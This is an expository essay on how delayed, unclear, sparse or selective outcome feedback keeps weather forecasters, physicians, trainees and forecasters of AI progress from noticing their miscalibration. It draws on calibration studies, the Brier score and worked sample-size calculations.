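# How feedback delay affects whether forecasters and AI developers notice their own miscalibration

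## What calibration is, and how delay hides errors in it

Calibration is the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events she calls 80% likely happen. Few people manage this without practice, and many never find out that they are miscalibrated, because they need to see many outcomes, each of which may take a day or a decade to arrive. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. Someone who gives a 30% chance to a war within ten years may wait the whole ten years, and even then one outcome is almost no evidence of whether 30% was a good estimate. AI developers make similar judgements when they estimate how useful or safe a system will be, and the time they wait for outcomes also varies widely.

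Miscalibration is a systematic gap, in either direction, between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The most common form is overconfidence, in which stated confidence exceeds the share of judgements that are correct. In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981) gave 71 people 200 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers (does the spleen filter blood or lymph?) and asked how sure they were of each choice, from 50% to 100%. All but five people were overconfident. On average, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by ten percentage points, and they were wrong more than 15% of the time when they claimed to be certain.

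### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

To explain the idea to some of the participants, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff invented two people, Paul and Baruch, who each answer 100 questions:

| Stated probability | Answers | Paul right | Baruch right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 15 (50%) | 18 (60%) |
| 60% | 10 | 6 (60%) | 8 (80%) |
| 70% | 10 | 7 (70%) | 8 (80%) |
| 75% | 20 | 15 (75%) | 13 (65%) |
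| 90% | 10 | 9 (90%) | 9 (90%) |
| 100% | 20 | 20 (100%) | 16 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 72 | 72 |

Paul and Baruch know the same amount. Paul is perfectly calibrated, but Baruch is underconfident when he says 50% and overconfident when he says 100%. His average stated probability is also 72%, the same as his share of right answers, so anyone who compared only those two figures would miss his miscalibration.

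Good forecasting requires not only calibration but also discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A third person who said "72%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated if 72% of the answers were right, but would not help anyone tell the safe answers from the doubtful ones.

The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Paul scores 0.167 and Baruch 0.209. The man who always says 72% scores 0.202, so Baruch would have scored slightly better by giving 72% for every question.

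The score goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a short paper from the US Weather Bureau. (Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure.) He wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say anything other than what they believed. The algebra is short. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

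q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

and the forecaster can do nothing about q(1 − q). The best she can do is to make p equal to q.

The same line shows why miscalibration is hard to see in a score. A forecaster who says 90% and is right 80% of the time has an expected score of 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17, and only the 0.01 comes from her miscalibration. A calibrated forecaster who says 80% about the same events expects 0.16. Her score is more informative when she compares it with the score she should expect if her own probabilities were calibrated. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, makes this comparison for two forecasting websites. It explains that someone who always says 90% should expect 0.09 if calibrated, and this forecaster's 0.17 is nearly double that.

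### Outcomes, tallies and delay

Outcome feedback is news of what happened in each case. Performance feedback is a summary of one's own record, such as the share correct at each level of confidence; the Baruch column above is an example. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability, compared each group with the observed frequency of rain, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale, which no single outcome could have shown.

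Kelly and Mandel (2024) review earlier experiments in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* and report that performance feedback improved calibration in several studies, though not in all. The results for outcome feedback are more mixed. It helped in some experiments, but in one it made people overcorrect into underconfidence, and another study linked it to hindsight bias, the feeling after the fact of having known all along. Both kinds of feedback depend on outcomes, so a delay in outcomes delays both. But a person can also have hundreds of outcomes and never tally them, and faster outcomes would not fix that.

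The commercial course that Kelly and Mandel tested on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts taught them that feedback should be "consistent, unambiguous, and immediate". Immediacy and clarity are different properties, but much of the evidence on delay does not separate them. Feedback delay is the time between a judgement and the arrival of its outcome. Machine-learning engineers call the true outcome a label, so they speak of delayed labels. Feedback clarity is how plainly the outcome shows whether the judgement was right. A bet on whether a 60-year-old will reach 100 can take decades to settle, but its outcome will be clear. A manager who predicts that a reorganisation will raise sales has the next month's figures within weeks, but he cannot see what sales would have been without it.

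Real questions can have both problems at once. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon reviewed 259 questions about AI on the forecasting website Metaculus. Forecasters had given five of the events at least a 75% chance of happening by the time he looked. Two had settled, and commenters on the site suggested that a third perhaps should have, so the count could be two or three out of five. Somebody also has to record each outcome. A man who had written many of the open questions told Dillon that he meant to settle up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but he had not done so eighteen months later.

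### How long an error takes to show

If every outcome is clear, how many outcomes does it take to notice that events a forecaster gives a 90% chance happen only 80% of the time?

Ten are far too few. The overconfident forecaster still has a 38% chance of getting nine or ten right out of ten, and a calibrated one will get eight or fewer about a quarter of the time. For a reasonably reliable verdict one can use the standard sample-size formula for proportions, in the version given in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook:

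n = [ (z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

Here p₀ is the stated probability, 0.9, and p₁ the real frequency, 0.8. The value z₁ = 1.645 limits the risk of accusing a calibrated forecaster to 5% (a one-sided test, which looks only for overconfidence), and z₂ = 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching the overconfident one. Putting in the numbers:

n = [ (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1 ]² ≈ 69

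So it takes about 70 settled forecasts, if they are independent. Out of 69, the calibrated forecaster gets 62 right on average and the overconfident one 55, and the dividing line falls near 58. The formula uses a normal approximation, and the correction NIST describes for whole-number counts would raise the figure to 79. The size of the forecaster's error changes the figure much more than this correction does. The same formula gives about 250 forecasts if she is right 85% of the time and 20 if she is right 70% of the time. If she claims to be certain, one wrong forecast is enough to refute the claim.

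A different method gives numbers of the same order. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) update a running statistic after every outcome and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit. In their simulations, when the true odds were half the stated odds (which turns a stated 90% into about 82%), the alarm came after 38 outcomes on average, and within 76 in nine runs out of ten. The average isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 70, because their simulated forecasts were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and forecasts near the middle of the scale reveal a shift in the odds sooner than 90% forecasts do. They also accepted a false alarm about once in every 200 outcomes.

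If a forecaster makes r forecasts a year and each takes D years to settle, collecting the 70 outcomes needed to judge their calibration takes about D + 70/r years. Even if every outcome were known immediately, the forecaster would still need 70/r years to make enough forecasts.

| Forecasts | Delay | Time to a verdict | Forecasts made by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | One day | About 70 days | About 70 |
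| One a day | Five years | 5.2 years | About 1,900 |
| Ten a year | One day | 7 years | 70 |
| Ten a year | Five years | 12 years | 120 |

The daily forecaster has 70 settled forecasts after 70 days, while the one who makes ten long-range forecasts a year needs 12 years. Seven of those years are due to the small number of forecasts, and the other five to delay. Delay also lets errors accumulate unnoticed. By the time 70 forecasts have settled, the long-range forecaster has made another 50 with the same mistaken sense of what 90% means. Checking a remedy takes just as long. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* points out that a person could make hundreds of ten-year forecasts today, learn nothing directly from them for ten years, then draw the wrong lesson and need another ten years to discover that.

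US presidential elections give forecasters quick but infrequent feedback. Some forecasters publish their final numbers the day before the vote, so they learn the outcome about as soon as they would for a next-day weather forecast, but only once every four years. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) simulated elections in which the favourite always had an 89% chance of winning and a perfectly calibrated forecaster always gave that probability. This forecaster needed 28 years to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit tossing a coin, and 2,588 years to have the same chance against a rival with 85% accuracy.

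One might hope to get around this by scoring all fifty states separately. The trouble is that the states tend to go wrong together, for instance when the same polling error runs through all of them. In a simplified model with N forecasts in each of T elections, Grimmer and colleagues write the variance of the measured accuracy as

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

where σ² is the variance of a single result (right or wrong) and ρ is the correlation between any two results in the same election. Adding states makes N larger and shrinks the left-hand term. It does nothing to σ²ρ/T, which falls only as more elections go by.

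Correlated outcomes lengthen the wait for anybody. Suppose the ten forecasts our long-range forecaster makes each year have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, and different years are independent. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, so she needs about 196 forecasts instead of 70 and waits nearly 25 years for a verdict instead of 12. A correlation of that size seems plausible for long-range questions, because many of them depend on the same economy or, as with forecasts made in 2015, the same pandemic.

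### Questions that are still open

While they wait, forecasters will naturally look at the forecasts that have settled so far. These can mislead them, because they are not a fair sample of the full record. Statisticians call such an incomplete record censored, because some outcomes have not yet had time to occur or to settle.

Imagine 100 questions of the form "will this happen within ten years?", to each of which a forecaster correctly gives 30%, with the risk constant over the period. A question can settle as "yes" on any day. It can settle as "no" only when the ten years are up. The share that has happened after t years is 1 − 0.7^(t/10), which gives, on average:

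| Years passed | Settled yes | Settled no | "Yes" among settled | "Yes" if open ones count as no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 100% | 7% |
| 5 | 16 | 0 | 100% | 16% |
| 9 | 27 | 0 | 100% | 27% |
| 10 | 30 | 70 | 30% | 30% |

After two years, seven of the events she called 30% likely have happened. The right comparison is with the number that should have happened by then, which is also seven, so she has made no mistake. But if she counts only the settled questions, the share that happened is 100%, and she seems wildly underconfident. If she counts the open questions as "no", the share is 7%, and she seems to overestimate badly.

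This comparison works only if we know how the risk is spread over the ten years, which a forecast of "30% by 2036" doesn't specify. It also provides only weak evidence early on. If the true chance were 15% rather than 30%, about three events would have happened after two years, but a calibrated forecaster would see three or fewer about one time in twelve by luck.

Dillon ran into this problem with 41 Metaculus questions asking when some development in AI would occur. Seven had settled, six of them earlier than forecasters expected, which suggests that forecasters were underestimating the pace of AI progress. He then checked how many of the 41 they had expected to settle by that date. Forecasters had given eleven questions at least a 25% chance of doing so. Taking the lowest value in each of his probability bands, those forecasts implied at least five or six events, but four had happened.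 If anything, forecasters had expected too much too soon, though eleven questions, one of them in dispute, are thin evidence either way.

Researchers who test AI models as forecasters face a similar problem. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that asking a model live questions and waiting for the answers can take months or years. So researchers backtest by asking about events that have already settled and trying to keep later information from the model. But if a long-range question is in the test because it settled early, its inclusion reveals the answer. For example, if "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" had settled by 2024, the answer must be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which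 every possible answer could have been verified by the date of the test, which for the hundred questions above means waiting the full ten years.

To explain why a group of forecasters did or did not notice its own miscalibration, we need to know how clearly the outcomes showed whether the judgements were right, as well as how long they took to arrive. We also need to know how many outcomes there were, how many of those were independent, and whether anyone recorded a numerical prediction before the answer was known. Finally, we need to know which decisions had outcomes that anyone saw, because feedback can be selective. An employer, for instance, learns how the people it hired turned out but gets no such information about those it rejected.

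## Weather forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration, and physicians are a common example of poor calibration. The usual explanation is that forecasters get better feedback. They soon see whether it rained, while a physician may send a patient home and never learn what was wrong with her. But the forecaster's outcomes are also frequent and easy to read, so we can't tell from this contrast alone whether promptness matters.

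### Rain

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) collected the early evidence, starting with W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia. In 1906 Cooke reported on 1,951 weather predictions, each weighted by how sure he was. He was right 98.5% of the time when he felt almost certain, 93.8% when he had normal confidence and 78.7% when he was doubtful. He could evidently tell his safe predictions from his doubtful ones, but he never put a percentage on "doubtful", so nobody can say whether he was calibrated.

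Later forecasters did give percentages. The meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler studied forecasters in Hartford, and later in Great Falls and Seattle.

| Forecasts | Number | Period forecast | Stated probability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake City, 1951 | 1,095 | 12 hours | Too high over most of the range |
| Hartford, 1968 | 3,174 | 6 hours | Too high; very good if traces count as rain |
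| Hartford, 1968 | 2,936 | 12 hours | Very good; too low if traces count as rain |
| Whole of the US, 1967–68 | Over 16,800 | First period after the forecast | Off by 3 percentage points on average |
| Great Falls and Seattle, 1974 | 7,188 | The next day | Too high |

The Salt Lake City forecasters learned the outcomes within hours, but their probabilities were still too high. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. The nationwide forecasts of 1967–68 had about the same feedback delay and were much better, so something other than the delay must have changed.

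Practice in stating probabilities is the most likely reason for the improvement. The National Weather Service had begun issuing rain probabilities to the public in 1965, and Murphy told Lichtenstein and colleagues that he attributed the improvement to this experience. He also pointed out that the nationwide forecasts were made on the job, while some of the others were made in experiments. That would help explain why the Great Falls and Seattle forecasts are worse despite being later. They come from a trial of a computer system, in which forecasters gave one probability before seeing the system's output and another afterwards.

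The Hartford rows show that even rain can be an unclear outcome. The researchers didn't know whether the forecasters had meant to count traces (less than a hundredth of an inch) as rain, so they analysed the forecasts both ways. The same six-hour forecasts look overconfident about rain on one definition and well calibrated on the other, and faster measurements would not have settled which definition the forecasters meant.

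The nationwide data also provide an imperfect test of delay, because forecasters gave probabilities for three successive periods. Their average error rose from 3 percentage points for the first period to 5 for the third. Outcomes for the third period arrive later, but the weather is also harder to predict that far ahead, so we can't attribute the rise to delay. The forecasters seem to have known that the third period was harder to predict, because they used high probabilities less often for it.

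Forecasters learn the outcome of a temperature forecast as quickly as that of a rain forecast, but *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* describes how the Weather Service still issued temperatures without probabilities years after it began attaching them to rain. In one of Murphy and Winkler's experiments, two forecasters gave the probability that the next day's high would fall within a range of 5°F or 9°F. Their 241 probabilities were consistently too high. Other data on temperature forecasts showed no overconfidence, so this experiment doesn't establish that prompt outcomes do little for people who don't normally state probabilities. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Practice with rain may carry over.

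Bridge players get their results even faster. One pair bids for a contract, a promise to win a certain number of tricks, and a few minutes later everyone knows whether they kept it. In *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), Gideon Keren asked players to estimate the chance that the contract would succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, and the amateurs were clearly worse. Both groups learned the result at the end of every hand, so prompt feedback alone is not enough for good calibration. The experts had played far more hands but were also better at bridge, so we can't tell from this comparison whether practice or talent explains their better calibration.

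### Pneumonia

The best-known contrary case is *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981), in which physicians at an outpatient clinic estimated the probability that their patients had pneumonia. According to the 1982 update of the Lichtenstein review, nine physicians judged 1,531 patients who had come in with a cough. Among patients they gave the highest probability of pneumonia, around 88%, fewer than 20% had it.

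Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead report that the physicians responded sensibly to differences in how informative symptoms were, whether present or absent. The physicians had some ability to distinguish between patients, but the probabilities they gave were far too high.

Delay alone cannot explain the physicians' miscalibration if their clinic worked in the usual way. A clinic with its own X-ray machine can usually take and read a chest X-ray the same day, so the physicians could have learned the result about as quickly as a forecaster learns whether it rained.

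A shortage of outcomes doesn't easily explain the physicians' miscalibration either. Detecting the difference between 90% and 80% takes about 70 forecasts, but five patients are enough to detect the difference between 88% and 20%. If a physician gives five patients an 88% chance of pneumonia and two or fewer have it, she should doubt her 88%. That would happen only 1.4% of the time if she were calibrated, but 94% of the time if the real chance were 20%. The nine physicians saw 1,531 patients, about 170 each, and most of them probably gave at least five patients a very high probability.

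A physician can make this comparison, though, only if she knows that she said 88%. Weather forecasters publish their numbers, so anyone with a rain gauge can check them. Medical notes usually contain phrases such as "probable pneumonia", which fit almost any result. No one routinely tallies diagnoses for physicians, either. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, note that some clinicians receive report cards on outcomes such as deaths after surgery, but that none yet exist for diagnosis.

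The X-ray is also a more ambiguous outcome than rain. *Developing a diagnosis calculator to estimate the probability of bacterial pneumonia* (2023) starts from the premise that no test for pneumonia is definitive. A physician who sees a clear X-ray can reasonably wonder whether the infection was too early to show. If she prescribes antibiotics anyway and the patient recovers from a virus within a week, his recovery will look like confirmation that he had bacterial pneumonia.

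### Base rates, difficulty and the cost of a miss

Physicians might also overestimate pneumonia because they don't realise how rare it is among people with a cough. Suppose a patient has signs that are eight times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. If 3% of coughing patients have pneumonia, her chance is about 20%. A physician who thinks the base rate is one in three, perhaps because he trained on a hospital ward, will estimate 80% from the same signs. His estimate is about 60 percentage points too high, even though he interpreted the signs correctly.

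Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead concluded that their physicians appeared to use base rates correctly, which counts against this explanation in the original case. The explanation has better support in *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan for the diagnosis of Pneumocystis* (2024), in which 25 physicians estimated how common a fungal pneumonia was among patients with weakened immune systems and acute respiratory failure. Their typical estimate was 16 percentage points too high. After the researchers presented the study's results, the typical excess fell to two points. Physicians who had published on the disease or spoken about it at the group's meetings also overestimated how common it was. The physicians may have simply repeated a figure they had just heard, but they improved after one presentation, without waiting for patients' outcomes.

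Learning outcomes is still the natural way to correct a wrong base rate, which gives a theoretical reason to think that delay matters. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) asked when a person whose probabilities are consistent should expect to be calibrated. If she knows the outcomes of all earlier events each time she makes a judgement, she should always expect to be calibrated. If she doesn't, and she considers the events interchangeable, she should expect it only if she also considers them independent, so that learning one outcome wouldn't change her probability for the next.

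Suppose a physician moves to a new town, where she thinks the share of coughing patients with pneumonia is equally likely to be 5% or 45%. Until she learns some outcomes, she will give every patient a 25% probability of pneumonia. She knows she will be miscalibrated, because the true share is either 5% or 45%, but she can't tell in which direction. If she learns each outcome before she sees the next patient, and the first ten turn out not to have pneumonia, her estimate falls to just over 5%. If each outcome takes a year to reach her, she will say 25% to everyone she sees in the first year. So we should expect delay to do the most harm when people are new to a place or a problem and don't yet know its base rate.

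Difficulty alone does not explain physicians' miscalibration. Diagnosis may well be harder than forecasting tomorrow's rain, but physicians could remain calibrated by giving less extreme probabilities, as the forecasters did for later periods. Difficulty limits how well physicians can discriminate between patients, but it harms their calibration only if they fail to notice it.

The danger of missing an illness is a more plausible explanation, because overlooking pneumonia does more harm than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Tierney, Fitzgerald and colleagues (1986), in *Physicians Estimates of the Probability of Myocardial Infarction*, followed 492 emergency patients with chest pain. Physicians sent 149 of them to intensive care, 53 of whom were having heart attacks. They failed to send eight other patients who were also having heart attacks. Nearly two thirds of the admissions were false alarms,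 which may be quite reasonable when the alternative is to send home more patients who are having heart attacks.

This caution need not affect the stated probability. A physician can say "15%" and still admit the patient, because a 15% risk is too high to take. Christensen-Szalanski found in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that most physicians appeared to have a threshold above which they acted as though the patient had the disease, although the threshold varied considerably between physicians. Caution harms calibration when it changes the stated probability, as it may have in the Salt Lake City rain forecasts. *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts* (2008) found that the unequal consequences of overestimating and underestimating patients' survival were only part of the problem with physicians' predictions, because their underlying beliefs were also poorly calibrated.

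Some studies ask about hypothetical patients, so a wrong estimate can't harm anyone, though habits from the clinic may still influence the answers. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), residents, senior physicians and nurse practitioners read written scenarios, including one of suspected pneumonia. All three groups overestimated the chance of disease, both before and after they heard a test result. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) reports the same pattern among 414 family physicians in Istanbul. Their median estimate was 10% for a case in which the chance of breast cancer was 0.2%, and 5% for one in which the chance of cervical cancer was 0.01%.

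The Istanbul physicians had practised for 17 years on average. If 10% of women like the one in the scenario had breast cancer, a run of 29 without it would happen less than 5% of the time. Each physician had about 3,400 registered patients and must have come across many such runs. But women who stay healthy don't return to tell their physician that the 10% estimate was wrong, and the physician probably never gave them a number.

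### Selective feedback

The healthy woman who doesn't come back is an example of selective feedback. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth argued that people remain confident in poor judgements because their decisions often determine which outcomes they see, and can also change those outcomes.

An employer might have 1,000 applicants for 200 jobs and use interviews that don't predict performance, so the people she hires are no better than those she rejects. Sixty per cent of the applicants would do well in the job without help, and the company's training would enable half of the rest to do so, so 80% of the people she hires and trains succeed. She estimates an 80% chance of success for everyone she hires and a 20% chance for everyone she rejects.

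| | Applicants | Her stated chance | Would succeed if hired and trained | Outcomes she sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 200 | 80% | 160 (80%) | All 200 |
| Rejected | 800 | 20% | 640 (80%) | None |

She expected 160 of the 200 people she accepted to succeed, and 160 did. Her Brier score on them is 0.16, which is what a calibrated person should expect. On the people she rejected, it would be 0.52, about twice as bad as the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% for everyone, but she cannot calculate it because those applicants work elsewhere. Some of the success she does see is also due to the training. Without it, only 120 of her 200 would have done well.

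Faster outcomes would not help this employer. Even if she learned on the first afternoon how every new employee would turn out, she would still not know how the 800 applicants she rejected would have done. Hiring ten of them at random would help. Her probabilities imply that about two of the ten will succeed, but on average eight will. If her probabilities were calibrated, eight or more would succeed in fewer than one in ten thousand such samples. Few employers will want to pay ten salaries to people they think will fail.

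Physicians similarly select which cases they get feedback on. Christensen-Szalanski found that they were more likely to order an X-ray when they thought pneumonia more probable. This hides patients who had pneumonia but seemed not to. It doesn't hide overestimates, because a physician who says 88% and orders an X-ray can see if it shows no pneumonia. Selective feedback therefore explains rather little about the overestimates of 1981. Those physicians had, or could easily have obtained, evidence against their high estimates, if they remembered the estimates and trusted the X-rays.

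Selection can also teach physicians to look for the wrong signs. If they order X-rays mainly for coughing patients with a fever, nearly all the pneumonia they find will come with a fever. Fever will then seem to be an excellent sign of pneumonia, and they will order X-rays for feverish patients even more readily. Physicians at one outpatient clinic favoured the signs common among the cases they had X-rayed, although other signs predicted pneumonia better. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* extends the argument to medical research. If researchers study only diagnosed cases, their description of a disease leaves out the patients whom physicians overlook, and physicians who learn from that description continue to overlook them.

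### Kind and wicked environments

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), Hogarth later named these two kinds of situation. Outcomes reliably show people whether they judged well in a "kind" learning environment, but are missing or misleading in a "wicked" one. One of his examples of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for predicting typhoid. The physician felt patients' tongues on his ward rounds, and many of those he picked out fell ill a week or two later because he was spreading the infection with his hands. The outcomes were clear and came fairly quickly, but each one made him more confident in his ability to predict the disease.

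In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when anyone should trust an expert's intuition. They began as opponents. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that intuition should be trusted only if the environment is predictable enough to learn from and the expert has had a proper opportunity to learn it. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit seem to have had both. Some could spot infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, from signs that weren't all in the medical literature.

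Delay isn't part of either condition, although a long wait for outcomes clearly reduces the opportunity to learn. The conditions also concern whether an expert's judgements are accurate, which isn't quite the same as whether she is calibrated. Kahneman and Klein warn against taking a feeling of confidence as evidence of skill.

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could tell how each would do. The officer school sent back statistics showing that the assessments predicted almost nothing. He remained just as confident about each new candidate, and he named this the illusion of validity. The statistics already summarized results over many cases, so a lack of outcome data or of a tally cannot explain why his confidence persisted.

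### Residents who learned the answer at once

Most of these comparisons confound delay with something else. An experiment by Kuhn and colleagues at least removes the delay. They gave 69 Dutch residents in general practice 12 written cases, ranging from pregnancy to multiple sclerosis. For each case, the residents typed in a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. Thirty-four of them then saw the correct diagnosis beside their own and had to compare the two before moving on. The other 35 went straight to the next case.

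The cases were hard, and both groups got about 43% of the marks. The researchers scored wrong, partly right and right diagnoses as 0, 0.5 and 1, and converted low, middling and high confidence to the same scale so they could compare the two. The average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.46 with feedback and 0.42 without. Net overconfidence was 0.15 with feedback and 0.22 without. Chance could explain both differences. The results were much the same when the researchers left out the first three cases to give the residents time to learn.

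Kuhn and colleagues found a hint that feedback did harm when they analysed right and wrong diagnoses separately. Residents who got feedback were about as overconfident in their wrong diagnoses as residents who didn't, but more underconfident in their right ones (0.35 compared with 0.25). Seeing their mistakes seems to have made them less confident in general, which would reduce average overconfidence without helping them tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

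An earlier experiment with easier cases found that the same kind of feedback did improve calibration. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that its participants may simply have noticed that they were usually right and kept their confidence high. If so, people in both experiments learned how well they were doing in general but little about which of their diagnoses to trust.

The experiment shows that immediate, clear outcomes can fail to improve calibration across twelve cases. It can't show that delay is harmless, because no group received the answers late. Twelve cases are also very few compared with the thousands of forecasts behind the rain figures, and a nine-point confidence scale is less precise than a percentage. The residents saw every correct answer, but nobody showed them how often they had been right when they felt sure.

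## Laboratory training in calibration

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments that show people how well calibrated they are, and in many of them the participants improved. The experimenters choose when to give this feedback, usually after a whole batch of judgements. The improvement therefore suggests that people don't need immediate feedback on each judgement to become better calibrated.

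### Feedback after 200 answers

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980, *Training for calibration*) gave people 11 training sessions. In each one, a participant answered 200 general-knowledge questions and stated a probability for every answer. Stone and Opel (2000, *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*) report that the participant then received her Brier score, figures for calibration and overconfidence, and a graph comparing her stated probabilities with the share of answers she got right at each probability level. They say she discussed these results with an experimenter for five to ten minutes.

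The participants learned a great deal, almost all of it after the first of these summaries. The other ten sessions, with 2,000 more answers, added little.

This makes sense given how much a participant can learn from 200 answers. Suppose she is 80% confident on average and gets 70% right. Over 200 answers, chance typically moves the share correct by about three percentage points in either direction, so she can't easily blame a ten-point gap on bad luck. She could if she had given only 20 answers, because chance would then typically move the share by about ten points. Once she knows that she is ten points too confident, she can learn from a second summary only whether she has fixed it.

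The participants learned nothing about their performance until they had finished a session, so people can learn calibration without immediate feedback on each answer. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), a follow-up that retested people from the long course, mentions that nobody had told them the correct answer to any question during training. A participant could finish the course knowing that she was right only three quarters of the time when she said 90%, without knowing which of her answers were wrong.

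After training, participants improved modestly on several related tasks that also required probabilities, but not at all on two others. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then ran a second experiment with three sessions instead of 11, and found the same quick learning and limited transfer. About a third of all their participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training, and the researchers couldn't explain why some people seemed to need none.

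### The same wait, with and without a tally

Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared feedback that summarized performance with feedback that listed individual outcomes. Participants predicted the winners of 55 college football games in each of four weekly sessions and stated a probability for each prediction. Before each of the last three sessions, they received feedback on the previous week. One group received a list of its own predictions and probabilities beside the final scores. Three other groups received summaries, one about calibration, one about discrimination, and one based on a statistical breakdown of the Brier score.

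Calibration feedback improved calibration and made people less likely to give probabilities that were too high. The list of outcomes had very little effect. Every group got its feedback at the same point in the week, so delay can't explain the difference.

The list gave each participant her 55 probabilities and the 55 results, which was enough to work out her own calibration. In a quarter of an hour, she could have counted by hand how many of her 80% predictions came true. Evidently few participants did this, or did it well enough to change their behaviour. They received clear and reasonably prompt outcomes, but no summary of their own calibration.

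The kind of summary also mattered. People who received feedback about discrimination did no better than those who received outcomes. A forecaster who learns that she is overconfident knows roughly how to correct it, but if she learns that she can't tell winning teams from losing ones, she still has to learn more about football.

As in the earlier experiment, the improvement came in one step, but it came between the second and third sessions, after people had seen two summaries. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants had needed only one. The reason may be the size of the batches. With 55 forecasts, chance moves the share correct by about six points, so people could have put the first week's results down to bad luck. It may also take two attempts to understand a calibration table.

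Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, report more mixed results for the group that received only outcomes. Its overconfidence fell over the four weeks, but its calibration and average Brier score got worse, so whether outcomes helped or harmed the group's forecasting depends on the measure. Because every group received some feedback, we also can't tell whether the outcomes reduced overconfidence or whether four weeks of practice alone would have.

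### Learning the subject

People might become better calibrated simply by learning more about the subject. Stone and Opel tested this with art history. They showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks, gave two possible periods for each and asked for the probability that the work came from the later one. Half the slides were hard and half easy, based on how an earlier group of students had done.

The students then spent 45 minutes in one of three groups. Each person in the first group received a graph of her own calibration and a few minutes of personal advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities unless she had good reason for them. The experimenter asked her to repeat the advice, and she kept the graph for the second test. The second group heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each period and practised on 20 slides. The third group did an unrelated task. Afterwards everyone judged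 another 100 slides.

| Group | Slides | Right, before and after | Overconfidence in points, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own calibration graph | Hard | 56%, 58% | 19, 11 |
| Own calibration graph | Easy | 73%, 75% | 4, −2 |
| Art-history lecture | Hard | 57%, 71% | 18, 18 |
| Art-history lecture | Easy | 74%, 81% | 4, 11 |
| Neither | Hard | 58%, 60% | 19, 17 |
| Neither | Easy | 75%, 79% | 5, 2 |

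The graph reduced overconfidence without improving discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination, most clearly on the hard slides, but it made people more overconfident on the easy ones, where their accuracy rose by seven points and their confidence by 14.

Stone and Opel consider this a reasonable mistake. The lecturer presented the features of each period as though they were reliable, and the students couldn't know how often the rules would be wrong. In an older experiment on telling European from American handwriting, people studied samples and had to find the rules themselves. They got 71% right, compared with 51% for people who had no samples, and they were less overconfident. Perhaps they expected less of rules they had come up with themselves.

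The evidence for the graph is weaker than the table suggests, because the group that got no training also became a little less overconfident. Compared with that group, the improvement was only just statistically significant on hard slides and was not significant on easy slides. The evidence that the lecture raised overconfidence on easy slides is much stronger.

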